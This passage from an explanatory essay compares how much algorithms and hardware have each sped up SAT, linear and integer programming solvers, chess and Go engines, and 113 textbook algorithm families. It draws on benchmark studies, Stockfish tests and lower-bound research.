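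On instances that both old and new solvers could solve within 24 hours, algorithms had made LP about 9 times faster and MILP about 50 times faster. Koch and colleagues also ran old software on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, and found that hardware had become about 20 times faster. The combined speedups are about 180 for LP and 1,000 for MILP. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms contributed about 73 percent as much as hardware in LP and 130 percent as much in MILP, so LP falls within Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent and MILP lies above it.

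A 50-fold speedup in MILP solvers over twenty years is about 22 percent a year. This is close to the rate Grace measured for SAT, a factor of 1.5 every two years, although her averaging method tends to give lower figures.

Part of the gain that Koch and colleagues attribute to algorithms arguably belongs to hardware. They ran the new solvers on one processor core and on eight, and kept the faster time. The old solvers could use only one core, except for some barrier codes. Using eight cores well takes new software, but a typical PC in 2001 had only one core. The choice of instances probably inflates the measured gain too, because Koch and colleagues left out the easiest ones and developers had tuned the newer solvers on the same test collections.

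The averages also leave out the largest gains. The 240 benchmark instances in the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, a public library of MILP problems, include 149 that no old solver finished within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers finished 123 of these in under ten minutes, and their geometric mean time for all 149 was 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues excluded these instances from the average because the result would have depended on the time limit. Including them would have given a speedup factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit.

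For nine MILP instances, they also compared the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new solvers on the modern computer. The last column estimates the software speedup by dividing the combined speedup by 20, the average speedup from hardware.

| Instance | Old nodes | New nodes | Old time (s) | New time (s) | Combined speedup | Rough software factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 131 | 24 | 54 | 1.62 | 33 | 2 |
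| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 | 3.50 | 57 | 3 |
| neos-1122047 | 64 | 1 | 79 | 1.28 | 62 | 3 |
| mod011 | 16,671 | 3,288 | 926 | 5.77 | 160 | 8 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 | 2.11 | 209 | 10 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 | 1.49 | 935 | 47 |
| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 | 0.10 | 2,680 | 134 |
| bell5 | 687,056 | 915 | 411 | 0.03 | 13,700 | 685 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 | 2.67 | 43,725 | 2,186 |

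The estimates are rough because the hardware factor varied between instances. In the tests of old software it ranged from about 15 to 47, and it was lower when other programs kept the modern computer busy. For the instance nw04, both generations of software took about two seconds on the modern computer, so the true software factor is about 1 rather than the estimated 2. Running times as short as 0.03 seconds are also hard to measure precisely, and listing the constraints in a different order can change how long a solver takes. Still, an error of a factor of two or three is small compared with the thousandfold range in the last column.

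Smaller search trees explain much of that range. On bell5, the number of nodes fell by a factor of about 750, close to the rough software speedup of 685. On air05, the number of nodes rose slightly, so the tenfold gain must have come from processing each node faster. Among the 339 MILP instances that Koch and colleagues considered, the number solved without branching rose from 2 to 25.

### From unsolvable to easy

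Koch and colleagues describe a typical life cycle for a problem instance. At first no solver can handle it, and it almost always takes a better algorithm to change that. Its solving time then falls steadily as both algorithms and hardware improve. Once the instance is easy, almost all further gains come from hardware. Two instances at different stages can therefore show very different software speedups over the same period, even if solvers will eventually handle both equally well.

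No solver could handle zib03, a linear program with 29 million variables, when it became public in January 2008. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days. A little over a decade after its release, newer software on a machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours. This is about 200 times faster, though much of the speedup may be due to the larger machine.

MIPLIB instances are classed as easy if a standard solver can finish them within about an hour, hard if they take longer or need special methods, and open if nobody has proved a solution optimal. When the 2003 edition came out, it had 22 easy instances, 3 hard and 35 open. By the end of 2010, according to *MIPLIB 2010*, an article on the next edition, 41 were easy, 15 hard and only 4 open.

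Koch and colleagues name five instances from the 2003 edition that remained unsolved despite substantial effort: dano3mip, liu, momentum3, protfold and t1717. At least one, dano3mip, still seems to be unsolved, as MIPLIB's *instance details dano3mip* listed it as open in June 2026. MIPLIB listed liu as open in April 2024, and a table in MIPLIB's *instance details t1722* also listed t1717 as open. For momentum3, MIPLIB's change log, which runs to 2024, records better solutions but no proof that any of them is the best. The status of protfold is less clear, but some special method had apparently already solved it by 2010. Four instances were open then, and they must be the other four, because people have found better solutions to those since 2018.

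Size alone doesn't explain why these instances are so hard. The instance liu, a chip-layout problem, has only 1,156 variables. Two relatives of dano3mip have the same number of variables and constraints as it does, but MIPLIB lists both as easy. Only 69 and 115 of their variables are yes-or-no, compared with 552 in dano3mip.

Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much. Koch and colleagues found only 14 instances that these solvers took between two and 24 hours to solve, so allowing twelve times as long added few solutions. Fichte and colleagues found that hardware and algorithms reinforced each other in SAT, but in MILP better algorithms now partly limit the gains from newer hardware. Newer processors mainly offer more cores, which can work on many nodes at once, and better algorithms leave fewer nodes to work on.

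Koch and colleagues report that each new algorithmic idea affects a smaller subset of problem instances than the last, although solvers were still improving significantly with every release.

### The 43,500-fold speedup

The best-known figure for progress in LP is far higher than 9. In 2002 Bixby ran the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and it took 29.8 days on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first. All three used a form of Dantzig's 1947 simplex method, so the gain came from carrying out the same basic method better.

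A more famous version comes from the optimization researcher Martin Grötschel. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by scientific advisers to the US president, quotes him as saying that a production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. The numbers match Bixby's model, since 82 years is about 1,000 times 29.8 days, so the 82 years were probably calculated rather than measured.

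One model can't represent LP as a whole, and this one's speedup is well above average. An earlier study by Bixby put the algorithmic gain in LP between 1987 and 2001 at about 1,000-fold, roughly 40 times smaller than 43,500. Koch and colleagues summarize that study and other comparisons of CPLEX versions by Bixby and colleagues, by Andrea Lodi, and by Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling.

| CPLEX study | Problem | Period | Average speedup | Speedup on difficult instances |
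|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby | LP | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | Over 20 |
| Bixby and colleagues | MILP | 1997–2002 | 12 | 528 |
| Achterberg and Wunderling | MILP | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | Up to 79 |
| Lodi | MILP | 1991–2007 | 68 | – |

As in SAT, the speedups were largest on difficult instances, which in the 1997–2002 study were those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

Lodi's figure also shows how much a reported speedup can depend on the method. For the same two versions of CPLEX, Bixby gives a speedup of 29,530. He multiplied the gains between successive versions, while Lodi compared the first and last versions directly. Timeouts probably lower Lodi's figure, because the first version solved only 15 percent of the instances within the time limit, compared with 67 percent for the last. Multiplying can overstate the speedup if each new version is tested on the instances that are difficult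 at the time. The product then combines gains on different instances, and there may be no single instance that became 29,530 times faster to solve.

Bixby did not expect LP to keep up its early pace. In his 2015 slides he warned that there had been "little progress since 2004", and he repeated this in the 2017 version of *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*. This is roughly compatible with the factor of 9 found by Koch and colleagues, since part of that gain may date from before 2004 and part came from using several cores. Koch and colleagues also note that often no particular algorithm had become faster, but the fastest available choice had. For MILP, by contrast, Bixby claimed in the 2017 slides a speedup of more than 1.3 million times since 1991, again calculated by multiplying the speedups between successive versions.

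### Linear programming on graphics processors

LP solvers have since started getting faster again, because of methods designed for graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Simplex and barrier methods spend much of their time on systems of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, and solving these takes irregular steps that GPUs handle badly. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used GPUs in 2020.

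The new methods avoid such systems. Most are variants of the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which works rather like a market. In the factory example, it would go like this:

1. The method starts with some production plan and some price for an hour of cutting and an hour of painting.
2. It makes more of any product whose profit exceeds the cost of the hours it needs, and less of any product whose profit falls short.
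3. It raises the price of hours that the plan overuses and lowers the price of hours that the plan leaves idle.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the plan and the prices settle.

The prices settle at $75 for cutting and $50 for painting. At those prices, the hours for a table cost $500 and the hours for a cabinet cost $400. All the available hours are worth $2,100, the same as the profit from the best plan, which proves that no plan can do better. Each round needs little more than multiplication and addition, so a GPU can update millions of quantities at once. But the method may need many rounds to reach an accurate answer.

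GPU solvers for linear programs (LPs) have improved quickly. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) report that their solver, cuPDLPx, is 7.1 to 8.4 times as fast as cuPDLP.jl, an earlier GPU solver, on LPs taken from MIPLIB, and 9.9 to 11.5 times as fast on a standard LP benchmark. These speedups are about as large as the entire algorithmic gain Koch and colleagues measured for LP over twenty years, though the starting point was a young program rather than a mature one.

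The lead over conventional solvers is much smaller. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) reports that another GPU solver, HPR-LP, was about 1.4 times as fast as Gurobi in one comparison and 1.9 times as fast in another. Such comparisons also reflect differences in hardware, since the two programs are written for different kinds of chip. According to Huang and colleagues, the advantage is clearest on extremely large LPs. They also report a result from semidefinite programming, a relative of LP in which the unknown is a matrix. On some very large instances of one graph problem, a GPU solver took 10 to 60 seconds, while earlier solvers on ordinary processors had needed at least dozens of hours.

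GPU solvers are weaker on problems that need high accuracy. Huang and colleagues put the solvers' typical tolerance at around one part in 10,000, and see the most promise on problems where small numerical errors do not grow into large ones. This is not a hard limit, since the tests of HPR-LP include a comparison with cuPDLPx at a tolerance of one part in 100 million.

MILP has gained much less. The nodes of a search tree can require very different amounts and kinds of work, which makes it hard to use a GPU fully. Each new node also differs only slightly from the previous one, so simplex can often start from the previous solution and repair it in a few steps. Bixby estimated that slow LP solving was the obstacle for only about 2 percent of MILPs, so even a much faster LP method would, on its own, make few more of them solvable.

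Researchers are now trying to use GPUs for the heuristics in MILP solvers, which look for good integer solutions without having to prove anything. The Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2026) reports that the year's Land-Doig competition for new MILP techniques was about heuristics that run on GPUs. A heuristic can use an approximate LP solution because the solver can check the resulting integer solution exactly afterwards.

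## Speedups in chess and Go programs

A SAT solver either answers or runs out of time, and an LP solver can prove that its solution is the best one. A chess program can rarely prove that its move is best, because it can't search all the ways a game might continue. It plays the best move it has found when its time runs out. Better software therefore plays better chess, and researchers have to convert that gain in strength into a speedup.

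### How a chess engine works

A chess engine looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies. Where it stops, it estimates which side is ahead and by how much. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side picks its best move. For decades, engines calculated the estimate, called the evaluation, with a formula in which experts gave values to pieces, safe kings and other features of a position.

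It doesn't need to look at every branch:

1. The engine examines move A. After the opponent's best reply, the engine is half a pawn ahead.
2. It turns to move B. The first reply it tries wins a knight, which leaves the engine about three pawns behind.
3. The opponent may have an even stronger reply to B, but B is already worse than A. The engine skips the remaining replies.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess engine skip positions that cannot affect its choice of move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning, each extra level of search would multiply the work by about 35. If the engine tries good moves first, pruning can reduce that factor to roughly the square root of 35, or about 6. Grace cites a similar estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn that an engine needs to be six times as fast to search one level deeper.

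Modern engines also skip or shorten the search of moves that merely look bad, which saves far more work but sometimes misses a strong move. *Useful data*, a page of documentation for the open-source engine Stockfish, reports that Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 levels. Stockfish 17 leaves more out of its search, so this ratio isn't a 338-fold speedup. Measuring the speedup requires comparing the versions at equal playing strength rather than equal depth.

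### From rating points to speedups

Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 means 76 percent.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, convert rating gains for Stockfish with a simple formula:

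speedup = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 100 points corresponds to a factor of e^(100/143), or about 2, in computer speed, so the new version on an old computer should play about as well as the old version on a computer twice as fast. A gain of 200 points corresponds to a factor of 4.

A major contributor to Stockfish recommended the constant. It matches a rule in *Useful data* that a 1 percent speedup is worth 1.43 points in games of one minute per player, though the page gives this rule only for speedups of less than about 5 percent. (All games in this comparison also add a fraction of a second per move.) In ten-second games, a 1 percent speedup is worth 2.10 points. With a constant of 210, the same 100-point gain would correspond to only a 1.6-fold speedup.

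The formula underestimates large speedups. In one of the project's tests, Stockfish played against itself with eight times as much time on one side, and that side came out 218 points ahead. The formula converts this lead to a factor of 4.6 instead of 8. Extra time brings diminishing returns, because a program that already finds most of what matters gains less from another doubling.

Part of the decline comes from the rating scale. Strong engines often draw, which pulls the score towards 50 percent even when one engine is clearly better. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that the gain per doubling falls much less at high levels if draws are left out. Testers often reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side, and each pair of engines plays such a position twice with colours reversed.

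These choices greatly affect the measured speedup from Stockfish 14 (2021) to Stockfish 17 (2024). The first row uses ratings from Computer Chess Index (2026), and the others use the Stockfish project's own matches. All rows are for one-minute games.

| Method | Elo gain | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Rating list, then formula | 61 | 1.5 |
| Direct match, balanced openings, then formula | 72 | 1.6 |
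| Direct match, unbalanced openings, then formula | 164 | 3.1 |
| Extra time the old version needs to draw level | – | about 16 |

The last method measures the speedup directly, without a formula. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, because the testers gave the old version at most eight times as much time as the new one, and it still lost. In ten-second games, six times as much time made the match roughly even. The formula therefore seems to understate recent progress badly, especially in longer games.

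Self-play can bias the results the other way. Many ratings come from matches between versions of the same program, and a new version may be especially good at exploiting the old one's weaknesses. Stockfish's developers announced a gain of up to 46 points for version 17 over version 16, while Computer Chess Index shows gains of 7 to 17 points, depending on the time limit. Different openings probably explain some of the gap. The bias may also partly cancel in the conversion, because the 1.43 points per percent figure comes from self-play too.

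### Fifty points and one stone a year

Grace worked mainly from rating lists. She found that the best chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, fairly smoothly until around 2008. Her estimate that hardware accounted for roughly half of this improvement is much less certain.

The rating lists often changed hardware, software and rating methods together. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, all the progress from 2007 to 2012 came in one jump in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. On another list, all the top programs lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. Old programs don't get worse, so the testers had presumably changed their method.

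The hardware share also depends on how many points each doubling of speed adds. Suppose computers doubled in speed every two years. If each doubling added 50 points, hardware would account for 25 of the 50 points gained each year, or half. Levy and Newborn estimated that one more level of search adds 200 points, or about 77 points per doubling, which would raise the hardware share to more than three quarters. They tried to confirm their figure from the records of 1978 to 1989, but Grace points out that their calculation implies better software contributed almost nothing in those years, which she finds implausible. Software clearly mattered later. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 1.1, the leading program of 2006, was about 200 points weaker than its successor, Rybka 4.1.

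A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for an even game measures the difference in strength. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, again with about half the gain from hardware. Progress was less regular in a yearly challenge against strong teenage players. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during a separate three-year period.

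By the late 2000s the best Go programs evaluated a position by playing out many semi-random games from it and counting the wins. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, improves with computing power much as chess search does. Doubling the computing power added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less above it.

### New engines on old computers

The rating lists mix the effects of hardware and software, so later experiments tried to vary them separately. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a conventional evaluation formula, would play on an old computer. Hippke limited the number of positions it could search, played it against slower versions of itself and against older engines, and used published benchmarks to match each search speed to older processors.

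Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a modern computer. At a processing speed of 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2,850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, which came out in 1994, ran about 70 million instructions per second. Three years later, IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, to beat Kasparov. Stockfish 8's largest lead over earlier engines equaled a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

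Hippke didn't reduce the experiment's memory to what a 1994 computer would have had, and the match between search speeds and years is only accurate to within a year or two. But an error of that size can't explain a hundredfold gap.

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how much of the progress in chess engines came from adapting them to bigger computers. A new engine might be better than older ones just because it makes good use of speed and memory that they never had. Its advantage would then shrink on an old machine. A software intelligence explosion requires software to keep improving without better hardware, and this kind of progress would be hard to sustain under that condition.

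Hippke's results suggest that adaptation is only part of the explanation, because Stockfish 8 kept a large lead even with 1990s levels of computing power. The lead shrank on the even slower 386-generation computers because, according to Hippke, a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

Christiano also wanted to know how much more computing power an old engine would need to match a new one. Roman Zhukov had described a test of this kind in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020). He played Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, against a version of Stockfish from April 2020, with each running on one core of the same processor. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move. Stockfish had about a thousandth as much time, 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move, and it won 52 games, lost 11 and drew 37.

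At least at this level of play, software had therefore become more than 1,000 times faster in 15 years, a gain of close to 60 percent a year. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), a later debate about the test, one participant estimated that the speed of a single core had risen less than tenfold in that time. If that is right, software contributed at least three times as much as hardware in orders of magnitude, far above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent. The comparison leaves out the growing number of cores, and including them would increase hardware's share.

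Another participant, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington, argued that most of this software progress was only possible because computers had gained so much memory and speed. His point about memory looks weak for this test, because Zhukov gave Stockfish only 8 megabytes to store positions it had already analysed, compared with 256 for Fruit, and PCs in 2005 had far more than 8.

Better hardware also helped with the research. Developers now test each change in thousands of very fast games, many of them on volunteers' computers. A programmer in 2005 could have run the 2020 version of Stockfish but could not easily have discovered all the improvements in it. If hardware stopped improving, future developers could still run as many of these experiments as they do now, but that capacity would stop growing.

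### Stockfish and a network from shogi

Erdil and colleagues applied their formula to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength from 2013 to 2024. By this measure, its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, close to the rate that Zhukov's test implies for the preceding 15 years. At that rate, efficiency would grow more than 6,000-fold in twenty years, compared with about 50-fold for MILP solvers. The number of tests that developers ran each day grew by 23 percent a year. Erdil and colleagues used this number to estimate returns to research effort of about 0.83.

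The curve has one large jump, in August 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) as an alternative to its evaluation formula. A neural network computes its output using layers of numbers that are adjusted as it trains on examples. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, this network trained on millions of positions that the engine had already evaluated by searching several moves ahead. It learned to estimate the result of such a search without carrying it out.

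NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor millions of times per move. The original design reduces the position to 256 numbers for each side, then to 32, to 32 again, and finally to a single score. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square relative to the king. When a knight moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the engine can adjust the first layer's totals instead of recalculating them. When developers disabled this shortcut in a later version, the engine's search speed fell by 46 percent and it lost about 68 Elo points.

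In the first tests, NNUE added about 90 points, equivalent to a 1.9-fold speedup by the formula. Ordinary progress, at 55 percent a year, would have taken about a year and a half to add as much. The jump is obvious on a chart of monthly results but modest on Grace's scale of years.

NNUE came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. For about five years, shogi programmers had borrowed Stockfish's search methods, which worked well in shogi almost unchanged. But they could not borrow its formula for evaluating positions, according to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), an account by the developer of a leading shogi engine. The formula's terms for bishops and pawns were of little use in a game with different pieces and rules.

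Shogi programmers therefore developed their own, and in 2018 Yu Nasu introduced NNUE. In 2019 Hisayori Noda added it to Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept and, according to the chess programming wiki entry *Stockfish NNUE*, to give something back to the Stockfish community. The combination was still weaker than ordinary Stockfish in June 2020, but with better-trained networks it was clearly stronger by August.

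NNUE's network design and training method carried over from shogi, but programmers had to train a new network on chess positions. They could do so quickly because the training method doesn't depend on expertise in a particular game, whereas writing a good evaluation formula does. It also helped that shogi engines already used a search derived from Stockfish's, so NNUE had been developed to work with a similar search.

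### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Neural networks arrived earlier in Go than in chess and changed much more. No one had managed to write a good evaluation formula for Go, and the playouts of Monte Carlo tree search were a crude substitute. AlphaGo, by the AI company DeepMind, added two large networks to the search. One suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most alternatives, and the other estimated who would win. DeepMind trained them first on games by strong human players and then on games the program played against itself.

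AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In DeepMind's tests, a version running on a single machine gave the leading commercial program, Crazy Stone, a head start of four stones and still won 77 percent of the games. At one stone a year, that lead equaled more than four years of progress. Part of the lead came from greater computation rather than better algorithms. AlphaGo ran on eight GPUs, while its rivals used ordinary processors, and its training had also required a great deal of computation.

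AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in December 2017, learned without human games. It started with only the rules and random play, then trained its network on the moves and results of its own games. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after about four hours of training and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after about two. In Go it beat AlphaGo Zero, a specialised predecessor, by 60 games to 40.

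AlphaZero trained in hours because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and dozens of newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. In 2019, David Wu's KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's re-creation of AlphaZero for Go, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

AlphaZero is good evidence that one learning method can replace separate bodies of expertise in several domains, but its three domains, chess, shogi and Go, have a lot in common. In each game, both players see the whole board, the rules are exact and the result is clear, so a program can generate as many training games as its computing power allows. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play shogi, so only the learning method was general, and each new game required another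 large training run.

AlphaZero's lead in chess was much smaller than AlphaGo's in Go. In its first match against Stockfish 8, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 percent, which equals a lead of about 100 rating points. Critics objected to the conditions, including the fixed time of one minute per move. In a later match of 1,000 games with more normal time limits, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 50 points. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers announced that version 11, which still used a handcrafted evaluation formula, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost. Ratings measured against different opponents don't add up exactly, but conventional methods had probably closed the gap in about two years. Chess programs were already mature and had a good evaluation formula, so they had less to gain from the new method than Go programs did.

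AlphaZero also fits Christiano's description of adaptation to bigger computers much better than Stockfish 8 does. It searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish because its large network took longer to evaluate each one, and it relied on chips built for such networks. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s. Leela reached a rating of about 3,000, but Stockfish 8 played equally well with about half as much computation, so the newer method would have been worse on hardware of that kind.

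### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish is still the strongest chess engine. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in September, gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Stockfish's rating for one-minute games on the Computer Chess Index list rose much less, from 3,605 for version 15, released in April 2022, to 3,627 for version 18. The direct comparison of versions 14 and 17 suggests that engines are still becoming much more efficient, and that ratings on the list have nearly stopped rising because near-perfect play and frequent draws leave little room for gains.

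Stockfish's developers have also combined the two neural approaches. Stockfish 19 still uses alpha-beta search and a descendant of the shogi network, but they trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. The large network's slow but accurate evaluations help train a small network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

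## Speedups across 113 textbook problems

SAT, optimization and chess have unusually good records, and they may not be typical of software. In 2010 the US president's scientific advisers wrote that gains from better algorithms had in many areas "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the evidence for this came from linear programming alone. For a broader sample, they traced the history of 113 problems that computer science textbooks treat as important.

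They compared algorithms by their asymptotic complexity rather than by timing programs. Asymptotic complexity is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, leaving out constant factors.

### How growth rates become speedups

The input size, n, might be the number of names in a list or the number of junctions on a map. In the table below, log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1, so log 16 is 4 and log 1,024 is 10.

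| Growth rate | Steps when n = 16 | Steps when n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 16 | 1,024 |
| n log n | 64 | 10,240 |
| n² | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 2ⁿ | 65,536 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

A computer running a billion steps a second would finish the n² steps for the larger input in about a millisecond, but it would never finish the 2ⁿ steps. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is called exponential. For example, a SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

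An algorithm that takes n log n steps is 4 times as fast as one that takes n² steps when n is 16, about 100 times as fast when n is 1,024, and about 50,000 times as fast when n is a million. The speedup from a change in growth rate therefore depends on the input size.

The maximum subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, went through several such changes. Given a list of positive and negative numbers, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −9, 2, the answer is the stretch 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9.

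The obvious method tries every stretch and adds up each one from scratch, which takes about n³ steps. Extending each stretch by one number at a time, and keeping a running total, avoids most of the adding and takes about n² steps. Jay Kadane's method of 1982 reads the list only once:

1. It keeps a running total, which starts at 3 and falls to −2 after the second number.
2. A negative total can only drag down whatever comes next, so the method drops it and starts again at 4.
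3. The total then goes to 3, 9, 0 and 2. The highest value it ever reached, 9, is the answer.

The times below are for a list of a million numbers, at a billion steps a second and with constant factors left out.

| Algorithm | Date | Growth rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenander, brute force | 1977 | n³ | 32 years |
| Grenander, improved | by 1978 | n² | 17 minutes |
| Shamos | 1978 | n log n | 0.02 seconds |
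| Kadane | 1982 | n | 0.001 seconds |

The total speedup is a factor of a trillion. Nobody can improve on Kadane's growth rate, because any method has to read all n numbers.

### Half the problems barely moved

Sherry and Thompson chose 11 fields that appear in most computer science degrees, such as cryptography, databases and bioinformatics. They took one textbook from each field for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, which gave them 57 books. They then followed the problems in those books through more than 1,137 research papers. They use "algorithm family" to mean all the algorithms that give exact solutions to the same problem. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 members.

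The average family has eight algorithms, but most of these did not improve the growth rate when they appeared. After its first algorithm, a family had only 1.44 improvements on average.

Sherry and Thompson were able to calculate an average yearly speedup from the histories of 110 of the 113 families. They compared these speedups with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark, which has averaged roughly 30 percent a year since 1978.

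| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family improves faster than hardware only when the input has about a trillion items. At an input size of a million, its efficiency doubles about every five years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes doublings every one to two years as common across the domains researchers have measured, so progress in those domains looks faster than on a typical textbook problem.

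The families vary widely around the median. Just under half show little or no improvement even for large inputs, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The fast-improving families typically went from an exponential algorithm to a polynomial one. One of them is matrix chain multiplication, where a series of matrices (tables of numbers) has to be multiplied in the order that takes the least work. In an example from *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu 2021), a thesis from the same group at MIT, one order for three small matrices takes 432 multiplications and the other takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of matrices. But the best order for a long chain is made up of the best orders for shorter chains, so a program can solve each short chain once and reuse the answer. This reduced the work to n³ steps for n matrices in 1973,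 and a cleverer method reduced it to n log n in the early 1980s.

For such families the yearly percentage means little, because nobody could ever have run the brute-force version on a million items. Later algorithms made the problem easy at that size, but the size of the "speedup" mostly reflects how infeasible brute force was.

The overall pattern does not depend much on how Sherry and Thompson drew the boundaries between problems. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, divided much the same material into 128 families. In that draft, 17, 30 and 45 percent of families improved faster than hardware at the three input sizes, and 13 percent were in the fast group.

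### Rare steps, and fewer of them

Algorithm families typically go decades without improving and then improve sharply, whereas processor speeds rose fairly smoothly. Between 1940 and 2019, a family whose best algorithm took n³ steps had a 1.55 percent chance per year of moving to n². At that rate, the average wait would be about 65 years. The yearly chance of moving from n² to n was 0.5 percent.

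Part of this is due to the measure, asymptotic complexity, which leaves out constant factors. A chess programmer can test thousands of small changes and keep the ones that help, but such changes usually affect only the constant factor. Making running time grow more slowly with input size usually takes a new idea about which work the program can skip. Averaging over the years hides the jumps. Spread over 1977 to 2019, the trillionfold gain in the maximum subarray problem comes to 93 percent a year, although none of it came in the last 37 of those years.

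The jumps have also become rarer. In the 1970s, 34 percent of the known families improved, while Liu gives a figure of 7 percent for the 2010s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that many problems may already have the best possible algorithm, that the easier ideas may have run out, or that researchers may have moved on to approximate methods.

To test whether algorithms for the problems had reached their limits, Liu collected lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can take fewer than a certain number of steps. In sorting, for example, three items can be in any of six orders. Two comparisons, each with two possible outcomes, can distinguish only four orders, so some lists of three need a third comparison. The same argument shows that sorting n items requires at least roughly n log n comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, needs about that many, so its growth rate can't be improved.

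By Liu's count, 64 percent of the families already have an optimal growth rate, and another 15 percent are close. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the group, puts the optimal share at around half. Either figure would explain much of the slowdown. The optimal share also matters for the takeoff argument, because a proven lower bound applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones. On these problems, even a superhuman researcher could only improve the constant factor or find ways to avoid solving the problem exactly in every case.

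"Optimal" is too strong a label for some of them, though. Liu includes NP-hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would also give one for SAT, and most researchers believe that none exists. If they are right, the travelling salesman problem will always take more than polynomial time, but the best possible algorithm may still be much faster than 2ⁿ.

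About 15 percent of Liu's lower bounds depend on an unproven assumption of this kind, and one of these assumptions has since turned out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the strong exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how slow SAT algorithms must be. The lower bounds for two problem families in Liu's list relied on it. One is sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA and which asks how many edits it takes to turn one string of letters into another. The best method in Liu's survey takes about n² steps, which may still be the best possible, but the proof no longer holds.

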